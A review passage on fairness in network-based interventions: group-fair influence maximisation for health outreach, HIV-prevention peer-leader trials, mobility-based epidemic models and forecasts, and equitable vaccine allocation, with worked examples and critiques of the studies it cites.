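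That assumption may be too optimistic for real platforms. Dwork and colleagues cite evidence that users accept connection requests from members of minorities less often, and they acknowledge that most useful relationships take some effort to maintain. The privileged user in the example would also gain more from another privileged contact (0.020), so cross-group suggestions benefit the network as a whole but leave that user with a smaller gain. On a professional network, where contacts pass on jobs, there is a good case for accepting this tradeoff. The case is weaker on a site used mainly to keep up with friends, unless visibility there also leads to work or important information.

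## Allocating limited help through a network: optimisation studies and field trials

A charity or health agency with a small budget can use the existing edges in a social network to reach more people than it could help directly. It picks a few people, called seeds, to inform, train or support, and relies on them to pass the benefit on to people they know. Choosing seeds to reach as many people as possible is called influence maximisation, a problem that Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos formalised in 2003.

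Most studies simulate the spread of information with the independent cascade model, in which everyone who receives the information gets one chance to pass it to each contact, succeeding with probability p. Suppose A knows B, B knows C, and p is 0.1. If A is the seed, B hears with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.01, so the expected reach is 1.11 people, counting A. If B is the seed, the expected reach is 1.2.

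Finding the best set of seeds in a large network is computationally hard. The usual shortcut, the greedy algorithm, repeatedly adds the person who most increases the expected reach. Because additional seeds bring diminishing returns, this method guarantees an expected reach of at least 63% of the best possible. The guarantee applies to the total number of people reached and does not ensure that the information reaches any particular group.

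### Two seeds and two groups

Suppose a network has 80 majority and 20 minority members, with no ties between the groups, and an agency can choose only two seeds. Each of the two best majority seeds reaches 10 people, and the best minority seed reaches 4.

| Seeds | Majority reached | Minority reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two majority members | 20 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 20 |
| One from each group | 10 (12.5%) | 4 (20%) | 14 |

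An agency that maximises the total picks two majority members and leaves out the minority, even if it has no preference between the groups. Splitting the seeds between the groups lowers the total from 20 people to 14, a loss of 30%. Researchers call this loss the price of fairness, and some express it as a ratio instead (here 20/14, or 1.43).

How much a fairness rule reduces total reach depends on how many friends the majority seeds share. If they share so many that the second seed adds only 3 people instead of 10, two majority seeds reach 13 people, while one seed from each group still reaches 14. The agency would then include the minority without any fairness rule.

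### Homophily, group size and sparse ties

In this example the groups differ in size, the minority seed reaches fewer people, and homophily is complete. A simple calculation can separate these factors. In it, each seed informs all their direct contacts, who do not pass the information on. The agency picks typical members of each group, not the best-connected ones, and maximises the expected total number of people informed. The first row uses the tie probabilities from the earlier calculation of unequal degrees.

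| Sizes of A and B | Chance of a tie | Best pair of seeds | A reached | B reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.10 within groups, 0.02 between | Both in A | 21% | 4% |
| 80 and 20 | 0.05 for every pair | Any pair (figures for both in A) | 12% | 10% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.10 within groups, 0.02 between | One in each | 14% | 14% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.10 within A, 0.045 between, 0.02 within B | Both in A | 22% | 9% |

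Homophily and unequal group size produce a large gap only together, as with the number of friends in the earlier calculation. When the groups are equal in size and equally well connected, splitting the seeds between them avoids overlap. Without homophily, majority seeds also know minority members.

In the last row, people link without regard to group, but members of B have fewer than half as many ties as members of A. The agency again picks two seeds from A, and B gets much less of the benefit. A researcher therefore also needs to know how many ties each group has before attributing a gap in reach to homophily.

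Group size can matter even if everyone has the same number of ties on average, because an agency looks for the best-connected people, and those in a larger group tend to have more ties. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Robust Graph Covering Problems*, analysed groups with few ties between them. In their model, the number of contacts of the best-connected people grows with log n / log log n, where n is the size of the group. This ratio is 2.7 for a group of 20 and 4.1 for a group of 10,000, so a small budget goes entirely to the largest group. When the smaller group has 20 people, their formula implies that correcting this imbalance reduces total coverage by less than 2%, whatever the size of the larger group, if all the chosen people do their job.

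Simulations can also vary homophily while keeping the people the same. *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (Stoica, 2023) describes one by DiMaggio and Garip (2011), who built networks among 2,257 Black and White respondents to a 2002 American survey and simulated the spread of internet use. More homophily widened the gap in adoption between the groups. The respondents also differed in income and education, so the simulation shows homophily adding to existing inequality rather than creating it.

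The effect of homophily also depends on which group the seeds belong to. *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models* (2021) varied the minority's share of the seeds separately. When few seeds belonged to the minority, lower homophily made access more equal. When many seeds belonged to the minority and transmission rates were asymmetric, the results showed no simple pattern.

### What counts as a fair allocation

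One possible rule, statistical parity, requires the same proportion of each group to receive the information. Giving each group its proportional share of the seeds may not achieve this. Suppose each majority seed reaches 10 people, each minority seed reaches 4, and there is no overlap. If the agency gives four seeds to the majority and one to the minority, it reaches 50% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Equal proportions would require five minority seeds for every eight majority ones, so the minority, a fifth of the population, would need 38% of the seeds. A weakness of the rule is that an agency can satisfy it by reaching fewer members of the majority without reaching anyone else in the minority.

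The maximin rule avoids this by making the lowest proportion reached in any group as high as possible. Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, relate the rule to the legal idea of disparate impact, where a policy succeeds much less often for one group than for others. With two seeds, maximin means choosing one from each group, because the lowest proportion is then 12.5% instead of zero.

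Maximin can greatly reduce the number of people reached if a group is small and isolated. In an example by Tsang and colleagues with only one seed, one person knows many others, while the only member of a second group has a single friend. If the popular person has 1,000 contacts and p is 0.1, seeding that person reaches 101 people on average. Maximin instead places the seed in the isolated pair and reaches an average of 1.1.

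Tsang and colleagues therefore propose another rule, which they call diversity constraints. Each group must do at least as well as it would if it left with its proportional share of the seeds and spread the information only among its own members. With five seeds, the majority is entitled to the reach of four and the minority to the reach of one. (Each share is rounded up, which can make small budgets unworkable. With two seeds, the majority is entitled to the reach of two and the minority to the reach of one, so no allocation satisfies both.)

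This rule prevents an agency from spending most of its budget on a group that is hard to reach, but it takes the group's existing ties as given. If an employer or a school kept the group's members apart, the resulting sparse ties reduce the group's entitlement. The rule also ignores ties to other groups when it calculates the entitlement, so homophily increases the amount a group is due. A minority whose members are friends only with the majority is entitled to no more than its own seeds, while an equally sociable minority that keeps to itself is entitled to much more. Maximin is easier to defend when past exclusion explains the sparse ties. Diversity constraints are easier to defend when reaching one group would use so much of the budget that many other people would go without help.

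Both rules also make the optimisation harder. In the two-seed example, the lowest proportion stays at zero after the first seed, whichever group it comes from, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing one person over another. Tsang and colleagues avoid this by treating each group's reach as a separate target and working towards all of them at once.

A fairness rule can also apply to individuals rather than groups, which avoids recording people's race or sexual orientation. Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019), in *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, propose maximising the probability of receiving information for the person least likely to receive it. They prove that this rule prevents an intervention from improving access only for those who already have more of it when it could have helped those who have less.

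Maximising the worst-placed person's chance of hearing does not always narrow the gap between groups. Suppose a seed has one contact, who could pass the information on to two other people, and the chance p of it passing along each link is 0.2. The last two people each have a 4% chance of hearing. Making the contact a second seed raises their chance to 20%, the best possible result for the worst-placed person. But the average chance for the original seed and the contact rises from 60% to 100%, so the gap between the two pairs widens from 56 to 80 percentage points. An agency that tried only to minimise the gap might reject the option that helps the worst-off most.

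### Gaps and prices among young people experiencing homelessness

Tsang and colleagues tested their rules on four friendship networks from earlier HIV prevention work, each of 60 to 70 young people experiencing homelessness in a major US city. They chose 15 seeds, set p to 0.1 and compared how well the seeds reached groups defined by birth sex, gender identity, race or sexual orientation.

The greedy algorithm reached almost nobody in the worst-off group by sexual orientation. It gave a minority group one seed in a single run and none in the others. Diversity constraints reduced the shortfalls from each group's entitlement by about 55–65%. Maximin usually raised the lowest proportion reached in any group further, but it did surprisingly badly on the entitlements, probably because it placed seeds in poorly connected groups where each extra seed achieved little.

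The price of fairness was between 1.05 and 1.15, which means that the fair allocations reached about 5–13% fewer people. But the number of seeds limits how high this price can go. Fifteen seeds reach at least 15 people, and no allocation can reach more than the whole network, so in a network of 70 people the price cannot exceed 70/15, or about 4.7. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (2020) proves the general limit, which is the number of people divided by the number of seeds.

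Because p is low, fairness here also depends largely on who becomes a seed. If each person has five contacts, a seed directly informs only 0.5 of them on average, so most of the people reached would be seeds. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how information travels between groups than the word "network" suggests.

Tsang and colleagues also used 20 simulated networks of 500 people, modelled on the Antelope Valley in California, with 25 seeds each. Similar people were more likely to be linked. When groups were defined by region, maximin had a price of fairness above 1.4, a loss of at least 29%. When they were defined by gender, the greedy algorithm performed slightly better than the fair ones, which Tsang and colleagues attribute to good mixing between men and women. This agrees with the calculation above, but comparing region with gender does not isolate homophily, because regions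 may also differ in size and in how many ties their residents have.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues studied a related task. An agency trains some people as monitors, who watch over their contacts, for example to notice warning signs of suicide, but some monitors may be unavailable. A person is covered if at least one contact is an available monitor. The study used five networks of 95 to 182 young people at two drop-in centres for homeless youth in Los Angeles. A third of the people could be monitors, and up to 10% of the monitors could be unavailable. The table shows the percentage of each group that a standard algorithm covered in the worst case.

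| Group | SPY1 | SPY2 | SPY3 | MFP1 | MFP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 78 | 88 | 96 | 44 |
| Black | 36 | – | – | 77 | 85 |
| Hispanic | – | 42 | 33 | 69 | 70 |
| Mixed race | 86 | 76 | 95 | 73 | 77 |
| Other | 94 | 67 | 69 | 28 | 72 |

The gaps are large, but the group with the lowest coverage varies between networks. It was white youth in MFP2 and Hispanic youth in SPY2 and SPY3. Rahmattalabi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how well connected each group is and how close it is to the centre of the network. That explanation fits the variation better than a disadvantage tied to one race. It does not establish how much of each group's position results from homophily and how much from having fewer friends of any kind.

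A maximin rule raised the coverage of the worst-off group. In SPY3, Hispanic coverage rose from 33% to 44%, White coverage from 88% to 90%, and coverage of the "other" group from 69% to 87%. Coverage of mixed-race youth fell from 95% to 85%. The rule reduced the unfairness, but Hispanic youth still had less than half the coverage of White youth.

Across the five networks, when every monitor was available, the worst-off group gained 16.6 percentage points on average and total coverage fell by only 0.3%. When up to five monitors could fail, the group gained 10.0 points and total coverage fell by 4.0%. The agency then has to place spare monitors in every group, which leaves fewer to place where they would cover the most people. The largest loss of coverage in any network was 6.4%. Rahmattalabi and colleagues may have understated the losses with failures, because they measured them against the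 standard algorithm's coverage rather than the best possible coverage.

How much total reach is lost to fair allocation depends on the network. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) compares newer methods for the maximin rule. With 50 seeds, its fastest method lost about 3% of total reach on one network but 14% on another. On the first network, it took half a second, while a method with a similar loss took more than an hour. Faster computation makes fair allocation practical in larger networks, but it doesn't remove the conflict with total reach where the network's structure creates one.

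### When a fairer choice reaches more people

Fish and colleagues tested the individual version of maximin on six networks with between 803 and 8,638 nodes. Their method, Myopic, makes the best-connected person the first seed and then keeps adding whoever is least likely to hear. In every comparison they present, Myopic gave the worst-placed person a better chance of hearing than TIM+, an algorithm designed to maximise average reach. In the network where they examined this most closely, Myopic also made people's chances depend less on how many contacts they had and how close they were to the centre.

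More surprisingly, Myopic also seemed to achieve a higher average reach than TIM+ in the three networks where Fish and colleagues compared them. They suggest that TIM+ may choose seeds whom the information would have reached anyway. This is the overlap from the two-seed example, and it is probably strong here because the comparison used values of p from 0.3 to 0.5, at which information spreads easily through the well-connected centre. Myopic took 9 seconds to choose 100 seeds in a network of 1,133 nodes, while TIM+ took 0.9 seconds.

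The six networks had no group labels, so the study cannot show whether the method narrows gaps by race or gender. It should narrow them if the worst-placed people belong mostly to one group, but if those people are spread evenly across groups, helping them may not bring the group averages closer together. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) also considers six networks too few for general conclusions and aims to test more.

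Stoica, Han and Chaintreau studied group differences directly in *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity* (2020). They compared three ways of choosing seeds by their number of connections:

- **Agnostic seeding** takes everyone above a single threshold, whatever their group.
- **Parity seeding** sets a separate threshold for each group, so that the seeds match the make-up of the population.
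- **Diversity seeding** also uses separate thresholds but sets them according to the reach they produce, which gives a mix between the other two.

In networks that follow Avin and colleagues' growth model, the best-connected people come disproportionately from the majority, so agnostic seeding selects few minority members. As a campaign grows, it adds less popular majority members, many of whose contacts have already heard the message. At some point, a well-connected minority member who just missed the selection threshold would reach more new people than the next majority member.

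Stoica's slides on the study give the size of campaign at which this happens in a simulated network of about 53,000 people, with a minority of 18.6% and strong homophily (ρ = 0.135). Diversity seeding reaches more people than agnostic seeding once there are more than 9,118 seeds, and parity seeding does so above 11,286. These are about 17% and 21% of the whole network. For smaller campaigns, agnostic seeding reaches the most people and fairness has a price. (The survey *FairSNA* (2022) states the condition the other way round, as if diversity seeding won below the threshold, which contradicts the slides.)

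Few advertisers could recruit a sixth of a population, but health programmes for small communities sometimes can. Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that interventions like theirs typically invite 15–20% of the network. However, the threshold comes from one simulated network, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage in a drop-in centre with 100 visitors. Stoica, Han and Chaintreau also checked their condition on a network of computer scientists and found that real networks often meet it. The condition depends on the network and the budget, so an agency can use it to judge when a fairer choice should reach more people, but cannot assume that one always will.

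*Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Algorithms Used to Disseminate Information* (2024) finds that small reductions in total reach allowed large gains in fairness in real networks, including one of households in a village. Like the other studies, it simulates the spread of information, so its results depend on people passing information on as the cascade model assumes.

### Field trials of HIV prevention

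*Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth Experiencing Homelessness* (2021), by Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, reports an unusually direct test of influence maximisation. The trial enrolled 713 young people at drop-in centres in a large US city and trained some of them as peer leaders, who encouraged their friends to use condoms and take regular HIV tests.

The trial had three arms. In the first, an algorithm chose the peer leaders to maximise the overall effect. In the second, the programme recruited the young people with the most connections as peer leaders, which is the standard method in public health. The third received no intervention. Young people in the algorithm's arm showed statistically significant reductions in key behaviours that risk transmitting HIV, while those in the other two arms did not.

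This trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it measured what people did, rather than only whether a message could have reached them. It supports using an algorithm instead of picking popular people. It does not test fairness, since no arm used maximin or diversity constraints, and the main results compare whole arms rather than groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. An average improvement could come from similar gains in every group or from large gains in the best-connected ones.

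A breakdown by group would have been hard to interpret in a trial of this size. If the arms were equal, each had about 238 people, and a group that made up 5% of participants would have about 12 members in each arm. Only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance. Friends also influence one another, so their outcomes are not independent and the trial provides less information than one with 713 unconnected people. A gap between groups would also not show that homophily caused it, because groups may differ in initial risk, how often they visit the centre or how much they trust the peer leaders.

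Incomplete data on friendships are a further problem in the field. Yadav (2019) notes in *Influence Maximization for Social Good* that most algorithms do not handle uncertainty about the network or the need to choose people in several stages. Uncertainty can affect small groups more than large ones. If staff interview a random fifth of the young people at a centre, the chance that they interview nobody from a group of five is about 33%, while for a group of 30 it is about 0.1%. Interviewees from other groups may name members of the small group as friends, but few will if homophily is strong. The algorithm would then have little evidence that these five people know anyone, and a fairness rule could protect them only if the agency knew they were there.

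## Epidemic models, forecasts and interventions

An infection can spread through the same friendships that spread health advice in a drop-in centre, and also between people who share a shop or office. In *Human mobility and the infectious disease transmission*, Lessani, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed 195 articles and found that movement and disease are strongly associated, particularly for respiratory illnesses. Epidemiologists therefore use mobility networks to forecast where cases will rise and to compare possible responses.

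Three claims about fairness in epidemic modeling need separate evidence: that segregated contact concentrates infection in some groups, that biased data make forecasts worse for some groups, and that policies chosen using models protect or burden groups unequally. A correct forecast of unequal infection in a segregated city supports only the first claim.

### From visits to infections

Most epidemic models sort people into four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered or dead). At each step of the simulation, some people move to the next state. The mobility network affects the move from susceptible to exposed, because a person's risk depends on whom they meet.

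*Promoting Fair Vaccination Strategies Through Influence Maximization* (Neophytou, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) describes a widely used epidemic model that Chang and colleagues built in 2021. Its edges link neighbourhoods to places such as restaurants, gyms and religious centres, and are weighted by the number of visitors in each hour. The model adds the infections residents catch at these places to those they catch closer to home. Researchers adjust its parameters until the simulated cases match the reported ones.

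Suppose 1% of the people in one neighbourhood are infectious and 10% of those in another. If ten people from each visit the same café, 5.5% of the customers are infectious on average, and everyone there faces much the same risk. If each neighbourhood has its own café, 1% of the customers are infectious in one and 10% in the other. Segregated places therefore preserve existing differences in exposure that shared places would even out.

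A calculation for a whole epidemic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two groups, A and B, are equal in size, but members of B have 50% more contacts, perhaps because more of them work in shops. Early in the outbreak, an infected member of A infects 1.2 other people and an infected member of B infects 1.8. The share of A that eventually catches the disease, z_A, satisfies

1 − z_A = exp(−1.2 × (share of A's contacts in A × z_A + share of A's contacts in B × z_B)),

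and B has the same equation with 1.8 in place of 1.2.

| Mixing | Infected in A | Infected in B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between groups | 52% | 66% |
| Half of all contacts kept within the group, the rest random | 48% | 69% |
| Complete segregation | 31% | 73% |

Homophily widens the gap here mainly by protecting A, and total infections fall from 59% of the population to 52%. If B makes up only a fifth of the population, segregation harms its members more, raising their infection rate from 57% to 73%. But homophily creates a gap only if the groups also differ in some other way. If both groups have the same number of contacts and each infected person infects 1.5 others, 58% of each group catches the disease however they mix, provided the outbreak reaches both.

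*A method for including additional socio-demographic factors in social contact matrices* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of New Zealand that divides people by age and ethnicity. In the model, differences in contact rates and assortative mixing could together produce substantial gaps in infection between groups. The size of these gaps depended on the groups' sizes and age structures.

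### Disadvantage in a neighbourhood's network

The best direct evidence that such patterns matter in real cities comes from Levy, Vachuska and colleagues (2022), in *Neighborhood socioeconomic inequality based on everyday mobility predicts COVID-19 infection*. They studied 1,977 census tracts in San Francisco, King County (which includes Seattle) and Wisconsin. They scored each tract's own disadvantage from seven measures, including poverty, unemployment and education. They then used 2019 phone data to calculate each tract's mobility-based disadvantage, the average score of the tracts its residents visited and the tracts its visitors came from, weighted by visits.

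This second score can predict anything only if mobility is segregated. If people travelled without regard to disadvantage, every tract in a city would exchange visits with a similar mix of other tracts, and all tracts would have nearly the same score.

Levy and colleagues used both scores to predict confirmed COVID-19 cases through February 2021, controlling for age, household size, population density, occupation, transport and racial composition. In all three places, the gaps by mobility-based disadvantage were larger than those by a tract's own disadvantage. The table compares tracts in the most disadvantaged quarter on both scores with those in the least disadvantaged quarter on both.

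| Place | Extra cases in the most disadvantaged tracts | Hidden factor needed to explain them (risk ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 23% | 1.76 |
| San Francisco | 99% | 3.40 |
| King County | 112% | 3.65 |

The last column shows how robust the result is. In San Francisco, an unmeasured factor could explain the whole difference only if it was associated with both disadvantage and infection, each by a risk ratio of at least 3.4. A factor that strong is unlikely after so many controls, but one strong enough to explain the difference in Wisconsin is quite plausible.

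The Wisconsin results are weaker in other ways too. Mobility-based disadvantage improved the predictions four to five times as much as a tract's own disadvantage, but both improvements were small. With the controls alone, the typical error was 106.5 cases per tract. Adding a tract's own disadvantage reduced it to 105.8, and adding mobility-based disadvantage instead reduced it to 102.7. Cases also did not keep rising with mobility-based disadvantage. The regression implies that tracts in the middle half had about 15% more cases than the least disadvantaged quarter, while the most disadvantaged quarter had only 11% more. Levy and colleagues suggest that ties to affluent areas may be especially protective.

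Neighbourhoods that exchange visits may also share poor access to testing, a lack of public investment or weak enforcement of masks and distancing. The study does not separate these explanations from the spread of infection along the edges. Its 2019 scores were almost perfectly correlated with those for 2020, so it cannot show whether travel during the pandemic caused the gaps. The study probably understates these gaps, since disadvantaged areas are likely to have had more undetected cases.

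Other work supports a role for contact. *Mobility-based contact exposure explains the disparity of spread of COVID-19* (Verma, Yabe and Ukkusuri, 2021) found that contact had a consistently larger effect on case growth in lower-income neighbourhoods of New York and Chicago. *What's next* (Richard and Lipsitch, 2023), a review of models of health disparities, describes a simulation of influenza by Kumar and colleagues. In that simulation, population structure and mixing accounted for only 33% of the difference in infection between high- and low-poverty census tracts.

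The gap between groups can also depend on when it is measured. In a model of New York by Ma and colleagues, described in the same review, groups with more contacts caught the disease earlier. As immunity built up in those groups, the gap in new infections could shrink or even reverse. A study that counted only new cases late in an epidemic might therefore miss a large gap in total cases.

### Forecasts that are worse for some groups

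A forecast can be accurate for a whole population but wrong for every group in it. Suppose phone data miss B's extra contacts in the example with half of all contacts kept within the group, and an analyst gives both groups the average value of 1.5. The model then forecasts that 58% of each group will catch the disease. The total is almost exactly right, so an analyst who checked only total cases would not notice that the forecast is about ten points too high for A and ten points too low for B.

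*Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling* (2021) provides evidence that gaps in phone data can distort epidemic models. People who generate more data have more influence on the recorded network. Wealthier people are over-represented, and their networks are denser and contain more long-distance connections. Simulations on the uncorrected network gave inaccurate estimates of an epidemic's speed and severity. Biased edges can therefore change a forecast, but a further comparison is needed to establish which groups receive less accurate forecasts.

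*A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* (Erfani and Frias-Martinez, 2023) made this comparison for 3,036 of the 3,142 US counties, using SafeGraph data on travel between counties from April to December 2020. It tested two types of model, a regression that predicts growth in cases from movement over the previous three weeks and a time-series model that also uses the past pattern of cases. Both had average errors of 10–20% for predictions one day ahead and 30–40% for predictions one week ahead.

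They then correlated each county's error with its characteristics. A positive figure in the table means errors were larger where the characteristic was higher.

| County characteristic | Regression, next day | Time series, next day |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Smartphone ownership | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Residents with a degree | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Population | −0.11 | −0.11 |
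| Median age | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Rurality | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Forecasts were worse in poorer, older and more rural counties. The pattern was statistically significant but weak. A correlation of 0.2 means rurality accounts for about 4% of the variation in how counties rank by error, and most of the correlations for forecasts a week ahead were smaller. It is unclear how the paper measured rurality, because it describes a scale from 1 to 6 but reports values up to 9.

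Erfani and Frias-Martinez attribute the pattern partly to the mobility data, because it appeared in both types of model. But both models also used the same case counts, and the paper acknowledges that under-reporting could have affected the results. Some of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. The errors are percentages of the actual number of cases, and small counts fluctuate proportionally more. By chance alone, a county with four expected cases will typically be off by two, or 50%, while one with 400 will be off by 20, or 5%. Running the same models without the mobility data would show how much those data contribute to the pattern.

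Two later papers suggest that mobility data are only part of the problem. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) examined a collection of forecasts from more than 50 research groups, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its official communications. Errors were often larger for racial and ethnic minorities and less urban areas. *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods* (Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods of correcting case counts for under-reporting. One narrowed the accuracy gap between majority-White and majority-minority counties and the other widened it, so the case data can also change the size of the gap.

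None of this establishes how much harm the errors caused. Erfani and Frias-Martinez measured errors without regard to direction, so a forecast that was too high counts the same as one that was too low. If an agency sends staff and tests where it expects cases, a county whose forecast is too high gets more than it needs, and a county whose forecast is too low gets too little.

### Lockdowns and reopening

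A stay-at-home order applies to everyone but is easier for some people to follow. *COVID-19 and income profile* (2020) found that high-income communities in the United States cut the distance of their non-work trips more than low-income communities did, and kept their distance more steadily afterwards. In Italy, Bonaccorsi, Pierri and colleagues found in *Evidence of economic segregation from mobility lockdown during COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) that movement fell more in municipalities with lower incomes and greater inequality.

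These results are opposite, but either can reflect a burden. People who keep travelling to work risk infection, and people who stop may lose their income. A mobility network records only whether the trips continued, so researchers need other data to tell which burden a group bore.

*Addressing the socioeconomic divide in computational modeling for infectious diseases* (Tizzoni, Nsoesie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study by Chang and colleagues mapped the movements of about 100 million Americans to half a million places and identified ways of reopening that would limit infections among the most deprived. Richard and Lipsitch report that people in lower-income areas reduced their movement less and that more of them caught the virus in crowded places. They add that the model assumed the effect of crowding, so the result is a hypothesis about why these people had more infections. On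 these accounts, the study is evidence of unequal infection, which a uniform restriction could leave in place. It does not establish that an intervention discriminated against anyone, although many papers cite it as evidence of unfair interventions.

Tizzoni and colleagues also describe a model of Santiago de Chile in which more equal social distancing would have prevented over 80% of the reported deaths. The number of deaths can therefore depend heavily on people's ability to stay at home. But the simulation changed people's behaviour directly, whereas a government would have had to find a policy, such as income support, that produced the change.

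Yücel, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of network centrality and income on slowing infection spread after outbreaks*, studied a different benefit of lockdowns, the time an area gains before its first case. They divided the São Paulo metropolitan region into 2,599 small areas and combined a travel survey with phone data on how much residents of each area reduced their movement in March 2020. They simulated outbreaks starting in every area. The table gives the typical delay in days for the poorest and richest quarters of areas. Central areas are those that receive travellers from many other areas.

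| Areas | Least central | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 7.71 | 7.23 | 6.86 | 6.34 |
| Richest quarter | 7.70 | 7.31 | 6.91 | 6.38 |

A lockdown delayed infection by about 1.3 days more in the least central areas than in the most central ones, while income made almost no difference. The formula for arrival times explains much of the effect of centrality. In the model, infection follows the most probable path from one area to the next, and a lockdown slows each step. With the paper's parameters, a 25% fall in movement out of an infected area adds about 1.4 days per step. Infection usually reaches central areas in fewer steps, so a lockdown delays it less there.

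The formula also makes the result for income less surprising, because the delay before an area's first case depends on how much people elsewhere reduce their travel, not on whether its own residents can stay at home. Their ability to stay at home would affect how many of them caught the disease afterwards, which the delay does not measure. Yücel and colleagues also suggest that the network may already reflect income, because people in poorer areas have longer commutes. Their study therefore supports the claim that protection varies with position in the network, but it is not good evidence that income is unimportant.

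### Who gets the vaccine

Researchers disagree about what a fair allocation of vaccines would equalise. *Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization* (2026) defines perfect fairness as uniform vaccination. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025) instead calls a strategy equitable if the burden of illness per person is the same in each group.

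The two definitions can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In the example with half of all contacts kept within the group, suppose a vaccine prevents infection completely and there is enough for 20% of the population.

| Vaccinated before the outbreak | Infected in A | Infected in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 69% |
| 20% of each group | 21% | 36% |
| 40% of B and nobody in A | 20% | 15% |

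Vaccinating equally gets a perfect score of 1 under the 2026 definition, while vaccinating only B gets 0.5, the lowest score possible with two groups. But vaccinating only B reduces the gap in infection from 15 percentage points to 5, and even members of A are slightly safer than if a fifth of them had received the vaccine. (The 2026 paper also minimises a weighted sum that includes its fairness score. Taken literally, a higher weight on fairness would favour less equal vaccination, though this may be a slip in the sign.)

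Equal vaccination also raises the ratio of infections in B to those in A from 1.4 to 1.7, although the gap in percentage points shrinks. Richard and Lipsitch describe the same effect in a study by Munday and colleagues, where equal coverage brings the low-risk group closer to eliminating transmission. Whether inequality grows depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference.

How much A gains from vaccinating B depends on contact between the groups. If they were completely segregated, vaccinating only B would leave 31% of A infected, while vaccinating 20% of A would prevent an epidemic in A. Strong homophily can therefore create a conflict between groups over who gets the vaccine, even when weaker homophily would let both benefit from the same policy.

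In simulations with real mobility data, helping disadvantaged areas first often also reduces total harm. *Strategic COVID-19 vaccine distribution can simultaneously elevate social utility and equity* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) modelled nine US metropolitan areas with a combined population of more than 75 million. It compared uniform allocation with policies that prioritised communities with more older people, lower incomes or more essential workers. Inequality in death rates fell by 28% by age under the first policy, 44% by income under the second and 46% by essential-worker share under the third. Total deaths also fell in most cases.

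However, a policy that reduced one kind of inequality could increase another, because older communities tended to have somewhat higher incomes and fewer essential workers. Vaccine refusal in poor areas also reduced the benefit of giving them priority. Giving them priority no longer reduced total deaths when vaccine acceptance in the lowest income group was a fifth of that in the highest, a much larger difference than surveys had found.

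The same study shows how relying on mobility alone could harm older people. They travel less, so a comparison model that used mobility but ignored age predicted unreasonably low death rates in older communities. A health department that followed this model might have given low priority to the people most likely to die.

Neophytou and colleagues used influence maximisation to choose neighbourhoods for vaccination in Philadelphia, New York and Chicago. They modelled infection the way the earlier studies modelled information, and looked for the neighbourhoods from which an infection would spread furthest. With enough vaccine for 5% of residents, vaccinating these neighbourhoods reduced infections more than choosing neighbourhoods at random or starting with those that had the oldest residents. The reduction was only slightly smaller when each racial or income group had to receive its proportional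 share of doses.

Under the policy of vaccinating the oldest neighbourhoods first, Black residents of the Philadelphia area had about 6,000 more infections than their share of the population would imply. But much of this gap would probably have existed without any vaccination, since the policy reached only one person in twenty. The estimate also assumes that people of every race in a neighbourhood are equally likely to catch the disease. If Black residents had riskier jobs than their neighbours, the true gap would be larger.

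*Learning Fair Policies for Infectious Diseases Mitigation using Path Integral Control* (2025) adds penalties for unfairness to an epidemic model, and the resulting policies prioritize lower-income regions. The paper claims to be the first to bring fairness into this type of model, although Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*, had already simulated how different vaccine allocations would distribute disease between groups.

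*Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation* (Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju, 2025) simulated vaccination in Johnson County, Iowa, and found that vaccine allocation could substantially reduce the disparity between a protected group and the general population with a negligible increase in total disease. But considering fairness when choosing a policy had very limited value if the disease model ignored social vulnerability, access to hospitals and working conditions. In the two-group example, for instance, an analyst who assumed A and B had the same number of contacts would expect equal vaccination to produce equal infection, and would see no reason to give B more vaccine.

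All these studies evaluate their policies in simulation, usually with the same model that helped to choose the policies. If phone data miss some of a group's contacts, a policy based on the model may give that group too few doses, and the simulation may then miss the resulting infections. The studies show that allocation can change the gap between groups, but they do not measure what happened when a health authority followed such a model.

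### Homophily in vaccine uptake

Protection can be uneven even when a vaccine is offered fairly, because people tend to make the same choice as their contacts about whether to accept it. *Vaccination homophily in ego contact networks during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey in which 83% of respondents were vaccinated. On average, 90.5% of vaccinated respondents' contacts were vaccinated, compared with 48.7% of unvaccinated respondents' contacts. Within households, the figures were 92.2% and 30.5%.

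Homophily this strong can turn a few scattered cases into an outbreak. Suppose an infected person would infect four others if nobody were vaccinated, and that the vaccine blocks infection completely. If people mixed at random, 17% of an unvaccinated person's contacts would be unvaccinated, so that person would infect 0.7 others on average and the outbreak would die out. With the observed homophily, about 51% of the contacts are unvaccinated, so that person would infect about two others. The infection could then keep spreading among unvaccinated people, even though the overall vaccination rate is the same.

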